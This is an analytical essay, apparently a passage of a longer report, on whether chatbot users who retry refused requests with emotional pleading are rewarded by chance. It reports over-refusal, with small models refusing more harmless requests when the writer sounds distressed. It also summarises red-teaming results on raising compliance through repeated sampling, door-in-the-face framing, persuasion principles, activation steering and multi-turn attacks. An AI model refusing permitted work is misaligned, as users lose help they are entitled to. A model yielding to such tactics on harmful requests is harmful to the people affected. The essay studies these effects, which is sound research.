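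The mixed example above simplifies these results by giving the 13% of combinations with any compliance a $p$ of 50%, in line with the median. The resulting average of 6.5% is close to the rate of about 6% that Larsen's figures imply across the four models. Larsen's real values are more spread out, so the number of new successes would not halve exactly with each retry. Some of the 454 combinations probably complied every time, so they would add successes on the first try but none on retries. Those with a low $p$ would still produce occasional successes long after the third try.

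### One hundred draws for each of fifty requests

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old and small model, 100 times without changing the wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. After one try, none of the 50 requests counted as a success under any of their three automatic judging methods. After 100 tries, the result depended heavily on the judging method.

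| How a success was judged | Requests with at least one success in 100 draws |
|---|---|
| The reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases | 100% |
| A trained classifier gives the reply a high risk score | 80% |
| A language model, Qwen3-30B, finds the reply specific and convincing and not a refusal | 50% |
| One author's informal reading | About 42% |

The 100% means only that every request produced at least one reply without a familiar refusal phrase. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. A user wouldn't feel they had gotten what they asked for, so the lower two figures are the ones relevant to a study of reward. Those figures are uncertain because nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy at this task, the author who read the replies had no written criteria, and judging errors accumulate over 100 draws, as false flips do.

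Even if the 42% is right, it isn't enough to work out how many tries a user would need. If all 50 requests had a $p$ of 0.54%, 42% of them would succeed within 100 draws, and the average wait would be about 184 tries. If 21 of the requests had a $p$ of 10% and the other 29 had a $p$ of 0, the result after 100 draws would look the same, but the wait for those 21 would average ten tries. Ordinary users would almost never see a retry succeed in the first case, but some would in the second. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how many requests have succeeded after each number of tries, which would distinguish the two cases.

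They hypothesize that safety training may make harmful replies rare without ruling them out. Alternatively, they say, more sampling may just produce more incoherent text, some of which the judge misclassifies as compliance. The experiment covers one model and a single set of 100 draws per request. It does show that a model can comply with none of the requests when each is drawn once and still comply with many of them on later draws, as the formula predicts for a small $p$.

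*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that automated attacks on the models of that time succeeded more often as the number of attempts increased.

### When the refusal stays in the conversation

A user who replies to a refusal, as the woman with the funeral did, changes the input. Each try then has its own compliance probability. If $p_k$ is the chance that try $k$ succeeds given everything said before it, including the refusals, then

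$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_K)$$

Suppose $p_1$ is 20%. If the refusal has no effect on the later tries, the user has the same 49% chance of success within three tries as before. If it lowers the later probabilities to 5% each, that chance falls to 28%, and if it raises them to 40% each, the chance rises to 71%. Measurements of regenerated replies can't determine which of these applies.

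Jordan's main experiment shows that an earlier refusal can raise or lower $p$. It tests the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment on people, which Jordan cites, 50.0% agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

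Jordan wrote 60 questions with the help of language models. Each asks for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as airlines or funeral providers. The larger request is a more extreme version of the same question, designed to make the model refuse. Nine production models received each small question ten times under each of four conditions:

- on its own
- after a harmless question on the same topic, which the model normally answered
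- after the larger version of the same question
- after a larger request about an unrelated topic

In the last two conditions, the model's reply to the large request, normally a refusal, stayed in the conversation. A final reply counted as compliance only if both judges agreed. The table gives compliance rates, except in the last column, which shows how many percentage points an unrelated refusal added or removed. That column comes from a separate run in which Jordan remeasured the direct rate.

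| Model | Small question alone | After an answered question | After the larger version | Change after an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −23.8 |
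| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −11.8 |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the small question about equally often when it was asked alone. When it was asked after the larger version, Opus 5 answered more than twice as often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never answered. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance.

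Attempts are not independent even without a refusal, since answering one harmless question first lowered the compliance rate for all nine models. All nine complied more often after refusing the larger version of the same question than after refusing an unrelated request, although for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro that difference could be chance. Jordan concludes that asking for less helps with every model, but that models respond differently to having just refused something, and that in some models this response outweighs the benefit.

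The result for Opus 5 needs care because both judges labelled its reply to the large request a full refusal in only 57.5% of the conversations. In many of the others, it supplied part or all of the ranking and then complied with the small question at least 97% of the time. After a full refusal, it complied 42.3% of the time. Using only the full refusals and comparing each question with its own direct rate, Jordan still finds a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on how the conversations are weighted. This is larger than the gap between 42.3% and 29.3% because the full refusals were concentrated on questions that Opus 5 was also less likely to answer directly.

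The gain didn't extend to other kinds of request. Jordan ran the same four conditions on the movable prompts, most of which were requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. No model's compliance rose significantly after the larger version. Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points, though with only 30 requests the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 33.3 points to a rise of 6.7.

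Jordan's explanation is that models stay consistent with whatever their earlier refusal covered, though this is inferred from the replies, not from anything measured inside the models. A model that has refused to declare an objective ranking of all airlines can still give a single opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to write instructions can't consistently write a shorter set. Song lyrics, like instructions, are a usable product, so if this explanation is right, asking for just one verse after a refusal wouldn't help much.

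All the large gains come from one type of question, asked in English, and Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Eight of the nine models were versions that their makers can update without notice, so the figures describe the models as they were in August 2026. More importantly for retrying, the final request was always smaller than the refused one or on another topic, whereas a user who retries with more emotion is making the same request again.

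In longer conversations, success appears to be much rarer after an initial refusal. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in seven languages using automated five-turn conversations. One language model wrote each follow-up message based on the replies so far, and another judged whether each reply was unsafe. By the fifth turn, 54.7% of all conversations had produced an unsafe reply, compared with 6.6% of those that began with a refusal, which made up 29% of the total.

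These two groups aren't directly comparable, because the first includes conversations that succeeded on the opening message, which made up 30.5% of the total. The published averages allow a comparison without them. About 40% of conversations began with a reply that was neither a refusal nor unsafe, and roughly 55% of those produced an unsafe reply later. Early successes therefore don't explain the gap between 55% and 6.6%.

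The low success rate after a refusal could still be the result of selection, because requests that a model refuses at the start are more likely to be ones it would refuse anyway. In the mixed example, 12.2% of all requests succeed over four tries, but only 6.5% of those already refused once succeed over the next four, even though the refusal itself has no influence. Singhania and colleagues attribute the low rate to the refusal staying in the conversation, which is plausible, but they didn't run the same conversations with the refusal removed. Jordan cites a 2023 experiment in which adding made-up examples of refusals to a model's input reduced the success of attacks, and that is stronger evidence that refusals have an effect of their own.

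Neither Jordan nor Singhania and colleagues tested the simplest way to retry in a conversation, which is to repeat the same request after the refusal. A team can run this test with requests its assistant has refused. For each one, it would collect, say, 20 responses with the refusal removed, as regenerating does, and 20 in which the identical request follows the refusal. The difference between the two compliance rates is the effect of leaving the refusal in place and asking again. The team would then collect a third set of 20, keeping the refusal and adding emotional wording to the repeated request, and compare it with the second set to measure the effect of the wording.

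## Separating the effect of emotional wording from chance

Suppose 1,000 people each send an assistant a plainly worded request that it has a 30% chance of granting. On average, 300 get what they asked for and stop. The other 700 are refused, and all of them ask again in distress. If neither the distress nor the refusal still in the conversation changes the 30% chance, about 210 of them succeed.

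Each of the 210 people has seen plain wording fail and distressed wording work. Across all 700, the success rate is 0% for plain wording and 30% for distressed wording. This comparison is unfair because it leaves out the people for whom plain wording worked. If the 700 had repeated the plain request, 210 of them would still have succeeded.

Expressing distress can seem to help even when it makes an answer less likely. If it lowers $p$ to 20%, 140 of the 700 still succeed, and each of them sees a refusal followed by an answer to a distressed retry, as before. Another 70 people would have got an answer by repeating themselves calmly, but they see only a second refusal, which doesn't suggest that their wording was to blame.

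A developer with access to the logs might instead compare the success rate of distressed retries with that of all first tries. This avoids the artificial 0% but is still misleading, because refused requests are less likely to succeed, on average, than requests in general. Suppose half of the 1,000 requests have a $p$ of 60% and the other half a $p$ of 0. The first-try rate is still 30% and the assistant still refuses 700, but only 200 of those can succeed on a retry. Plain retries of all 700 would produce 120 successes, or 17%. If distress raised the 60% to 70%, distressed retries would produce 140 successes, or 20%. That is worse than the first-try rate of 30% but better than the 17% for plain retries of the same refused requests, which is the fair comparison.

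### Regression to the mean

When results depend partly on luck, a better result is likely to follow an unusually bad one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a well-known example from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), experienced flight instructors had noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise backfires. But a very rough landing is usually partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better whatever the instructor says.

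Like the instructors, a user who pleads after a refusal is always responding to a bad result, and so credits the plea with any improvement. This applies only to requests whose refusal was partly due to chance. If $p$ is 0, there is no better average to regress to, and the next reply will be another refusal.

Researchers who try new wordings on refused requests can make the same mistake, and Jordan shows how to check for it. Jordan took 265 of the movable requests, which models had sometimes refused and sometimes not, all asking for something usable, such as instructions. Language models rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, and Jordan drew four new replies to each rewritten version. For 263 of the 265, all four replies complied. Using the refusal record of each original, Jordan calculated that about 29 would have done so if the rewriting had changed nothing, with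 a 95% range of 20 to 39, so luck can't explain the result.

However, the rewriting changed what the request asked for, while a plea changes only how the user asks. Jordan notes that the experiment still lacks a control that changes the wording but asks for the same thing.

### Accidental reinforcement

Regression explains why success often follows a plea that did nothing. Whether people then plead more depends on how they learn from such coincidences, and the classic experiment on this used pigeons. For *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner argued that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be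 doing when food came, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time.

Later researchers doubted this. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment with closer observation in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) and found that most of their birds ended up pecking just before the food arrived. If chance pairings had shaped the habits, the birds should have differed more from each other. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas likewise attributed the behaviour largely to the way pigeons normally look for food.

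The criticism also applies to chatbots. People already plead with other people who refuse them, so a user who pleads after a refusal may have had the habit before using chatbots. An increase in pleading over time would be better evidence that users learn it from chatbots, particularly if the increase was larger among users whose pleas had succeeded by chance.

The comparison with Skinner's pigeons is also imperfect, because they would have been fed even if they had stood still, while a user who does nothing after a refusal gets nothing. Asking again does help, even if pleading doesn't. Someone who always pleads when asking again can't tell from experience which of the two helped.

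### A test that separates the two

Repeating a refused request both unchanged and with emotional wording, as suggested in the previous section, gives a trustworthy comparison if a few refinements are made.

The tester starts from requests the assistant has refused and saves each conversation up to and including the refusal. Both kinds of retry then continue from the same saved text, because refusals differ. Jordan found that the odds of a smaller request succeeding after a refusal were about 5.3 times as high if the refusal had ended with an offer that already covered it. The association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and for whether the model had really refused the larger one, so the offer may not have been the cause. Even so, a test would be misleading if one group happened to get the more accommodating refusals. Saving several refusals for each request keeps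 the result from depending on one of them.

The order of the retries should be random. If the tester ran all the plain retries on Monday and all the distressed ones on Tuesday, an update to the model overnight would look like an effect of distress. Random assignment also avoids a problem with logs of real conversations, where users choose whether to plead. Those who do probably want different things, and want them more badly, than those who don't.

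A plea usually contains more than emotion. The woman who wanted song lyrics gave a reason, a funeral the next morning, and also said that she was desperate. The reason might change the decision by itself, and so might any extra sentence. A full test therefore needs five versions of the retry:

- the request repeated exactly
- the request with a calm sentence of similar length that gives no reason
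- the request with a distressed sentence that gives no reason
- the request with the reason, stated calmly
- the request with the reason, stated in distress

Comparing the two versions without a reason shows the effect of distress alone. Comparing the two calm versions that add a sentence shows the effect of the reason. If a calm explanation works as well as a desperate one, the assistant is responding to information, as it arguably should. Urgency, guilt and threats each need their own versions because they may have different effects.

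The judge should see the reply and the request without the emotional plea. It will still sometimes guess which version the model received, because models often acknowledge distress in their answers. It also needs a separate label for replies that offer only sympathy, which don't explicitly refuse but don't supply what the user asked for. When two judges disagree, the tester should count the reply as not complying rather than drop it. In Jordan's runs on requests from public collections, judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of replies in longer conversations, so dropping disputed replies would have removed a larger share from the direct-request side of the comparison.

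The number of draws needed depends on the size of the effect. With 20 draws of each kind on one request and a true refusal rate of 30% for both, the measured difference has a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points, which would hide nearly any realistic effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20%, the tester needs about 290 draws of each kind. Averaging over many requests takes far fewer draws per request, but the margin of error must then be calculated from the variation between requests. Otherwise, unusual results on a few requests could be mistaken for a general effect.

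### Distress raised refusals of harmless requests in two small models

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of distressed wording most directly, in *EmoRSS*. They took 512 requests from four public collections, half harmless and half harmful, and made two versions of each by adding an opening sentence that described the writer as either calm or distressed. The request itself stayed the same. They used 48 matched pairs of sentences to avoid depending on any particular phrase. A human rater and GPT-4o scored a sample of the complete messages. They rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher on a five-point distress scale and found that none of them changed what the request asked for.

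Half of the requests served to develop the method and the other half to test it. The results on the test half were:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, calm | Harmless requests refused, distressed | Harmful requests granted, calm | Harmful requests granted, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.19% | 21.35% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.25% | 22.91% | 1.56% | 0.52% |

Distress made both models refuse harmless requests more often, but it had no consistent effect on harmful ones. In one example, Llama explained to a calm writer how to write a story involving deception, but when the writer was distressed, it refused and suggested talking to a mental health professional. It seems to have treated the distress as a warning sign about the writer, although the request was no riskier.

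Miao and colleagues don't report how many replies they sampled for each request, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in these percentages is due to chance. Llama's refusals rose by about five requests out of roughly 128. If each request was sampled only once, a few borderline requests could produce that rise by chance. Qwen's larger rise is harder to attribute to chance, but its size is uncertain. When Miao and colleagues sorted 128 of Qwen's replies to harmless requests worded with distress by whether they gave a real answer, 18 (14%) did not, which is fewer than a refusal rate of 22.91% would imply.

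Another of their measurements avoids the problem of chance altogether, because it uses the scores from which a model draws its first token, and these hardly change from one run to the next. Miao and colleagues chose a set of tokens typical of refusals and an equally large set typical of compliance, and compared their scores:

$$M = \log\frac{\sum_{\text{refusal tokens}} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{\text{compliance tokens}} e^{z_i}}$$

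At a temperature of 1, $e^M$ is the odds that the first token comes from the refusal set rather than the compliance set. Distress raised $M$ by an average of 0.73 for Llama and 3.23 for Qwen, which multiplies the odds by about 2 and 25 respectively. The refusal rates rose much less because most harmless requests were far from the borderline. If the odds of opening with a refusal rise from one in 10,000 to one in 400, the user will almost certainly still get an answer.

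A team that can read its model's scores could make the same comparison between plain and distressed retries with little effort. It would still have to generate full replies, because a model that opens with an apology sometimes goes on to comply.

Miao and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect. They estimated how distress changed the model's internal activity in features related to refusal, and subtracted that change while the model was reading a distressed request. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 21.35% to 18.75% for Llama and from 22.91% to 17.97% for Qwen. A random change of the same size also reduced refusals, to 19.53% for Llama and 21.09% for Qwen, so the evidence that the effect works through these features is better for Qwen than for Llama. Subtracting 20 times the estimated change for Llama and 10 times for Qwen reduced refusals to 7.29% in both models. Compliance with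 harmful requests stayed at 0% for Llama and rose from 0.52% to 2.08% for Qwen.

For the question of retries, the main limitation is that the distress came with the first request, before any refusal. The added sentences also described the writer's state of mind without giving a reason for the request, so they resemble the woman's "desperate" more than her mention of the funeral. Both models are also small, and a commercial assistant in October 2026 may react differently, or even in the opposite direction.

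### Persuasion works, but persuasion is not distress

The evidence that wording in general can raise compliance is much stronger. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The requests asked for help making six controlled substances, which the researchers chose because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each principle, they wrote one version that used it and a control version of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all.

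| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With the principle | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An earlier, easier request that the model granted | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The standing of the person asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | 9 |
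| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour done first | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce that pattern across this many conversations. Some gains were much larger than the average. Penn Today reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% in one comparison where the only difference was that the question came from a sister instead of a stranger.

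None of the seven principles appeals to distress. Most of them give the model a claim about who is asking, what others do or what has already happened. Praise is friendly, if anything the opposite of distress. Scarcity comes closest to urgency, but in the example the researchers publish, the deadline belongs to a computer system and no person is in trouble. Reciprocity may resemble guilt, since both appeal to a sense of obligation, but the favour in this study came with no reproach. Commitment produced the largest gain, but it depends on the model having just said yes, and a user who retries with emotion does so after a refusal.

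The control column may be more useful to a tester than the gains. All seven controls made the same kind of request about the same six substances to the same three models, and none used the principle it was a control for. Yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Neutral differences in format and context therefore shifted the rate by up to 38 points, more than any of the principles did. If a distressed retry also differs from the plain one in length, format or background, those differences could easily have a larger effect than the emotion. Meincke and colleagues caution that the effects varied a lot with how they worded each principle, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

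Meincke and colleagues' results also don't apply to every earlier exchange that went well. In their commitment condition, placing a granted request before the real one raised compliance by 36 points. In Jordan's experiment, an answered question lowered compliance for all nine models, including the same version of GPT-5 mini that Meincke and colleagues used. The requests were different, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but we can't predict from either one what a distressed message after a refusal will do.

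### Other measurements point in different directions

Some experiments change the model's internal activity directly and leave the user's wording alone. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions inside three models that correspond to valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. Pushing a model towards low arousal raised refusals on the XSTest collection from 8% to 86%. Pushing it towards high arousal lowered refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Pushes in random directions had very little effect. The researchers suggest that words typical of refusing and words typical of complying lie in different parts of this emotional space, so a push in one direction makes one kind of word more likely.

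Distress is unpleasant and high in arousal. Its arousal alone should reduce refusals, but Miao and colleagues found that distressed wording increased them. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, so a difference between models doesn't explain the conflict. One possible explanation is valence. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), pushing models' internal activity towards unpleasant valence cut the probability of unsafe output by 52.7% compared with a neutral state, and pushing it towards low arousal cut it by 21.7%. If these effects apply to a distressed message, its unpleasantness would make the model more cautious and its agitation would make it less cautious, and either effect could be larger. Another possible explanation is that the model responds to signs in the message that the writer may be vulnerable, which are absent when its internal activity is pushed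 directly.

In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put stressful material in the system prompt and then tested the model's resistance to attacks. Miao and colleagues cite the result as showing that such priming can increase compliance with harmful requests. But an operator writes the system prompt, and users can't normally change it, so this isn't evidence about how a user's emotional plea affects refusals.

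*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models that accept speech by giving them the same harmful instructions spoken with different emotions and at different intensities. Some emotions produced far more unsafe replies than others, and moderate intensity was often the riskiest. If text works similarly, a user who makes each message more emotional than the last could pass the most effective intensity and have less success from then on. They probably wouldn't notice, because chance also affects whether each new message is refused.

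*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) put emotional wording in a follow-up message, as a retrying user would, and found that it changed how small models behaved. But the study used coding problems and didn't measure refusals.

None of these experiments compared plain and distressed wording when repeating a request the model had just refused, which would be the decisive test. Jordan cites a 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained persuasion after a refusal could override a model's safeguards. But persuasion can work through arguments, repetition or emotion, so this result doesn't show what role distress plays. The effect of pleading with a real assistant after a refusal is therefore unknown, and it may well be positive for some requests and negative for others.

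### When pleading earns the reward

What is being rewarded depends on the test results, and the table shows five possible patterns. The apparent gain is the improvement users would credit to emotional wording, having seen plain wording fail every time. The real gain is the difference in success rate between an emotional retry and a plain one.

| Plain retry succeeds | Distressed retry succeeds | Apparent gain from distress | Real gain from distress | What earns the reward |
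|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points | Nothing does |
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 20 points | The distress |
| 30% | 50% | 50 points | 20 points | Retrying, and the distress adds to it |
| 30% | 30% | 30 points | 0 points | Retrying alone |
| 30% | 20% | 20 points | −10 points | Retrying, and the distress reduces it |

Escalation is truly rewarded only in the second and third patterns. Even when distress raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, most of the successes credited to it would have happened anyway. Out of 700 distressed retries, 350 would succeed, but the same number of plain retries would have produced 210 successes.

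The second and last patterns look identical to users. In both, plain wording has failed and a distressed message succeeds one time in five, so pleading seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. If reward strengthens whatever came immediately before it, as the hypothesis assumes, users in both groups should learn to plead to about the same extent. An assistant can therefore teach people to plead even if pleading makes it less likely to help them.

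Users are unlikely to correct the mistake through experience. A user could find out that distress doesn't help by making some retries plainly and others in distress, but they would need about 290 of each, the same number as the tester, to reliably detect a drop from 30% to 20%, and about 90 of each to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. Few people meet that many refusals, and their requests vary, which makes the comparison harder.

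If a habit of pleading lowers $p$, it also gives the user more occasions to plead. When $p$ is 30%, a user who keeps trying needs 3.3 tries on average to get an answer, and at 20% they need five. If they have learned to plead from the first message, they now plead five times on average for each answer, and every answer comes right after a plea.

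## What experiments on intermittent reward predict

A user who has seen distressed messages succeed one time in five has received an intermittent reward, whatever caused the successes. Psychologists have studied such rewards since the 1930s, mostly in rats and pigeons but also in people. Their results give some reason to expect the user to keep retrying, but psychologists disagree about what causes this persistence, and their explanations lead to different predictions for a chatbot.

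### Pigeons on ratio schedules

In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) recorded how pigeons pecked for grain under many rules. In one variable-ratio experiment, they moved two birds straight from a reward for every peck to a reward after an average of about 40 or 50 pecks. Both birds soon pecked quickly, one at about 1.75 pecks a second and the other at almost three.

Over the next 16 sessions, Ferster and Skinner raised the average requirement to 360 pecks, with individual requirements from 1 to 720. One of the two birds could then keep up about seven pecks a second for a whole session and stop for more than an hour in the next, while the other pecked in short bursts with pauses of 10 to 70 seconds. The increase had to be gradual because a bird stops pecking altogether if the average gets too high. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules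 with a Molar View*, still lists the failure of ratio schedules to sustain responding at low rates of food among the basic facts a theory has to explain.

Fast pecking on a ratio schedule also brings more food, so the extra food alone might have caused the speed. To check, Ferster and Skinner linked two boxes. Whenever a bird on a variable-ratio schedule earned food, the next peck by a bird in the other box earned food too, however few pecks that bird had made. By the fourth session, the bird on the ratio schedule was pecking two to three times a second and the other bird less than once a second, although both received food equally often. Ferster and Skinner's explanation is that food on a ratio schedule nearly always arrives during a fast run of pecks and rarely after a pause, so it strengthens fast pecking. But the experiment worked properly with only one of the two pairs. In the other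 pair, the bird on the ratio schedule slowed down and eventually failed to complete a requirement of 1,980 pecks in the last four hours of the session.

Birds kept pecking long after the food stopped for good. After a schedule averaging 110 pecks per reward, one bird made about 3,000 more pecks at its old speed. After a schedule averaging 173 pecks per reward, the count was about 5,000. At the old reward rates, those pecks would have earned about 27 and 29 rewards. Long pauses followed, broken by runs at close to the original speed.

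### People also quit later after occasional rewards

Psychologists call the extra persistence that follows occasional rewards the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. *The Effect of Contingency on Expectation of Reward in Selective Learning* (Gore, 1966) describes the 1939 experiment by Humphreys that began this research in people. Before each trial, 78 people guessed whether a second light would follow the first. In one series, the second light followed on all 24 trials and then never again. In another, it followed on half of the 24 trials and then never again. Once the second light stopped appearing, the share of people guessing "yes" took three trials to fall to 10% in the first series and nine in the second.

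The experiment had two flaws. Everyone went through the reliable series first, so the order may have affected the results. And once the second light stopped coming on, guessing "no" was always right, which rewarded people for changing their guess. In 1950, Detambel removed the second flaw by giving people two keys, neither of which worked after training. Their choices then drifted only towards 50%, but still did so faster after reliable reward.

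Lewis and Duncan's 1958 slot-machine experiment is closer to a chatbot user's situation, because the players could quit whenever they liked. Gore reports that each player put a disk into a modified machine and pulled a lever. The machine paid out on either 25% or 100% of the first eight plays, then stopped paying. Players who had won on 25% of those plays kept going longer than those who had won every time. Eight plays with about two wins were therefore enough to produce the effect in people, whereas Ferster and Skinner's pigeons had dozens of sessions.

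In several human experiments reviewed in *Resistance to extinction and rate of lever-pulling in human subjects* (Van Fleet, 1963), people kept responding longest after rewards stopped if they had been rewarded at an intermediate rate. In a guessing task with rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the 25% group persisted longest and the 0% group hardly persisted. With an eyeblink response, the 50% and 75% groups persisted longest. Grant and Schipper, who ran the eyeblink experiment, suggested that rarer rewards have two opposing effects: they make it harder to notice when rewards stop, but they also build a weaker habit.

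In Van Fleet's experiments, people pulled two levers in a particular order to earn chips. Those who had earned a chip for 25% of their correct responses persisted longest, and those who had earned one for every correct response gave up soonest. People who had earned more chips in total also gave up sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every reward strengthens a habit.

Outside the laboratory, the effect is less certain. According to *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), field research has failed to support the prediction that occasional reward makes learning more robust. In the paper's own laboratory experiment, occasional reward made people choose an option more often after its advantage ended, but it reduced their choice of that option during training by much more. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes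 frequent gamblers as slower to stop responding once reward ends, but notes that the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that people take longer to notice that rewards have ended when the rewards were only occasional. *Resistance to Extinction*, a textbook chapter, attributes this idea to Mowrer and Jones. Someone whose requests have always succeeded will notice the first refusal, but someone who succeeds on one try in five has often seen several refusals in a row. At that success rate, a run of refusals has to reach 14 before the odds of it happening by chance fall below 5%. At one success in 50 tries, it has to reach 149. If this explanation is right, a clear sign that retrying no longer works should quickly stop people from retrying, whatever their history.

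Gallistel and Gibbon instead proposed that animals estimate how often reward comes, and give up when they have gone too long without it by that estimate. According to *Affective–associative two-process theory*, the number of expected rewards that fail to appear is what matters. Ferster and Skinner's extinction results fit this well, since the birds kept up their speed for nearly the same number of missed rewards under both schedules. It also accounts for much of Humphreys's result, because nine trials at 50% are 4.5 missed lights, compared with three after the reliable series. On this view, people trained on rare rewards keep trying longer because they need more tries to collect the same evidence, not because they are more stubborn.

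Experiments with mice support this account, though not conclusively. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments that controlled the rate of reward over time and found no partial-reinforcement effect. Another team used a similar method and reported that the effect remained. But according to the first paper, that team's mice were already responding at different levels before extinction began.

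Amsel's explanation relies on frustration, which a missing reward causes only in an animal that expects one. An animal rewarded occasionally feels frustrated, keeps going and is then rewarded, so frustration becomes a cue to continue. An animal that has always been rewarded first feels frustrated in extinction, when the rewards stop, and it hasn't learned to keep going when frustrated. For chatbot users, this would mean that an annoying refusal triggers more retries than a polite one, particularly among those who have previously succeeded while annoyed.

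Capaldi proposed that the cue is the memory of recent failures. Someone who has succeeded right after two refusals has learned to try again after two refusals, but not after ten. The longest run of refusals that ended in success should predict persistence better than the average success rate, and the tone of the refusal shouldn't matter much. Wheeler tested assumptions of both theories and notes that their predictions are identical in many cases. A chatbot developer could try to distinguish the theories by varying the tone of refusals and checking users' histories for long runs of refusals that ended in success.

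Nevin's theory of behavioural momentum makes a different prediction, that richer rewards can make behaviour more persistent. The name comes from an analogy with a moving object. The response rate corresponds to speed, and the amount of reward in a setting corresponds to mass, which makes the behaviour harder to disrupt. For extinction, Nevin and colleagues used an equation of this form:

$$\log\frac{B_t}{B_0} = -\frac{t\,(c+dr)}{\sqrt{r}}$$

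Here $B_0$ is the response rate before extinction, $B_t$ is the rate after time $t$ in extinction, and $r$ is the earlier rate of reward. The constant $c$ represents the effect of breaking the link between response and reward, and $dr$ represents the effect of the sudden change in conditions, which is greater when rewards were more frequent. The decline is slowest when $r = c/d$. Above that rate, rarer rewards make behaviour more persistent, as in the partial-reinforcement effect, but below it they make behaviour less persistent.

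In this theory, the mass also includes rewards that the behaviour didn't earn. Nevin found that giving pigeons extra free food made them peck more slowly but made the pecking harder to disrupt. An assistant that helps with nearly everything gives its users many rewards that they didn't get by pleading. If the theory applies here, users might keep pleading for a long time even if it has seldom worked.

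### How people could learn to plead harder

All these explanations concern whether someone keeps responding. For retries to also become more emotional, the person's behaviour has to change when rewards stop, and a reward has to arrive while they are behaving differently.

The first part has some support. A temporary increase in a behaviour after its reward stops is called an extinction burst. In *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice*, mice that had pressed a lever for the drug pressed it more in the first session without the drug than they had before, and much less by the seventh. Behaviour can also become more irregular. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, mice's previously rewarded actions seemed to be spaced less evenly after the reward stopped.

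Researchers have also measured how hard people press a button. According to *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, Alessandri and Lattal found that bursts of force became less likely after the first 30 seconds without reward. In the newer experiment in that paper, three of ten people in the comparison groups also briefly pressed hard at the start of sessions in which rewards were still available, so a hard press isn't always a reaction to losing a reward.

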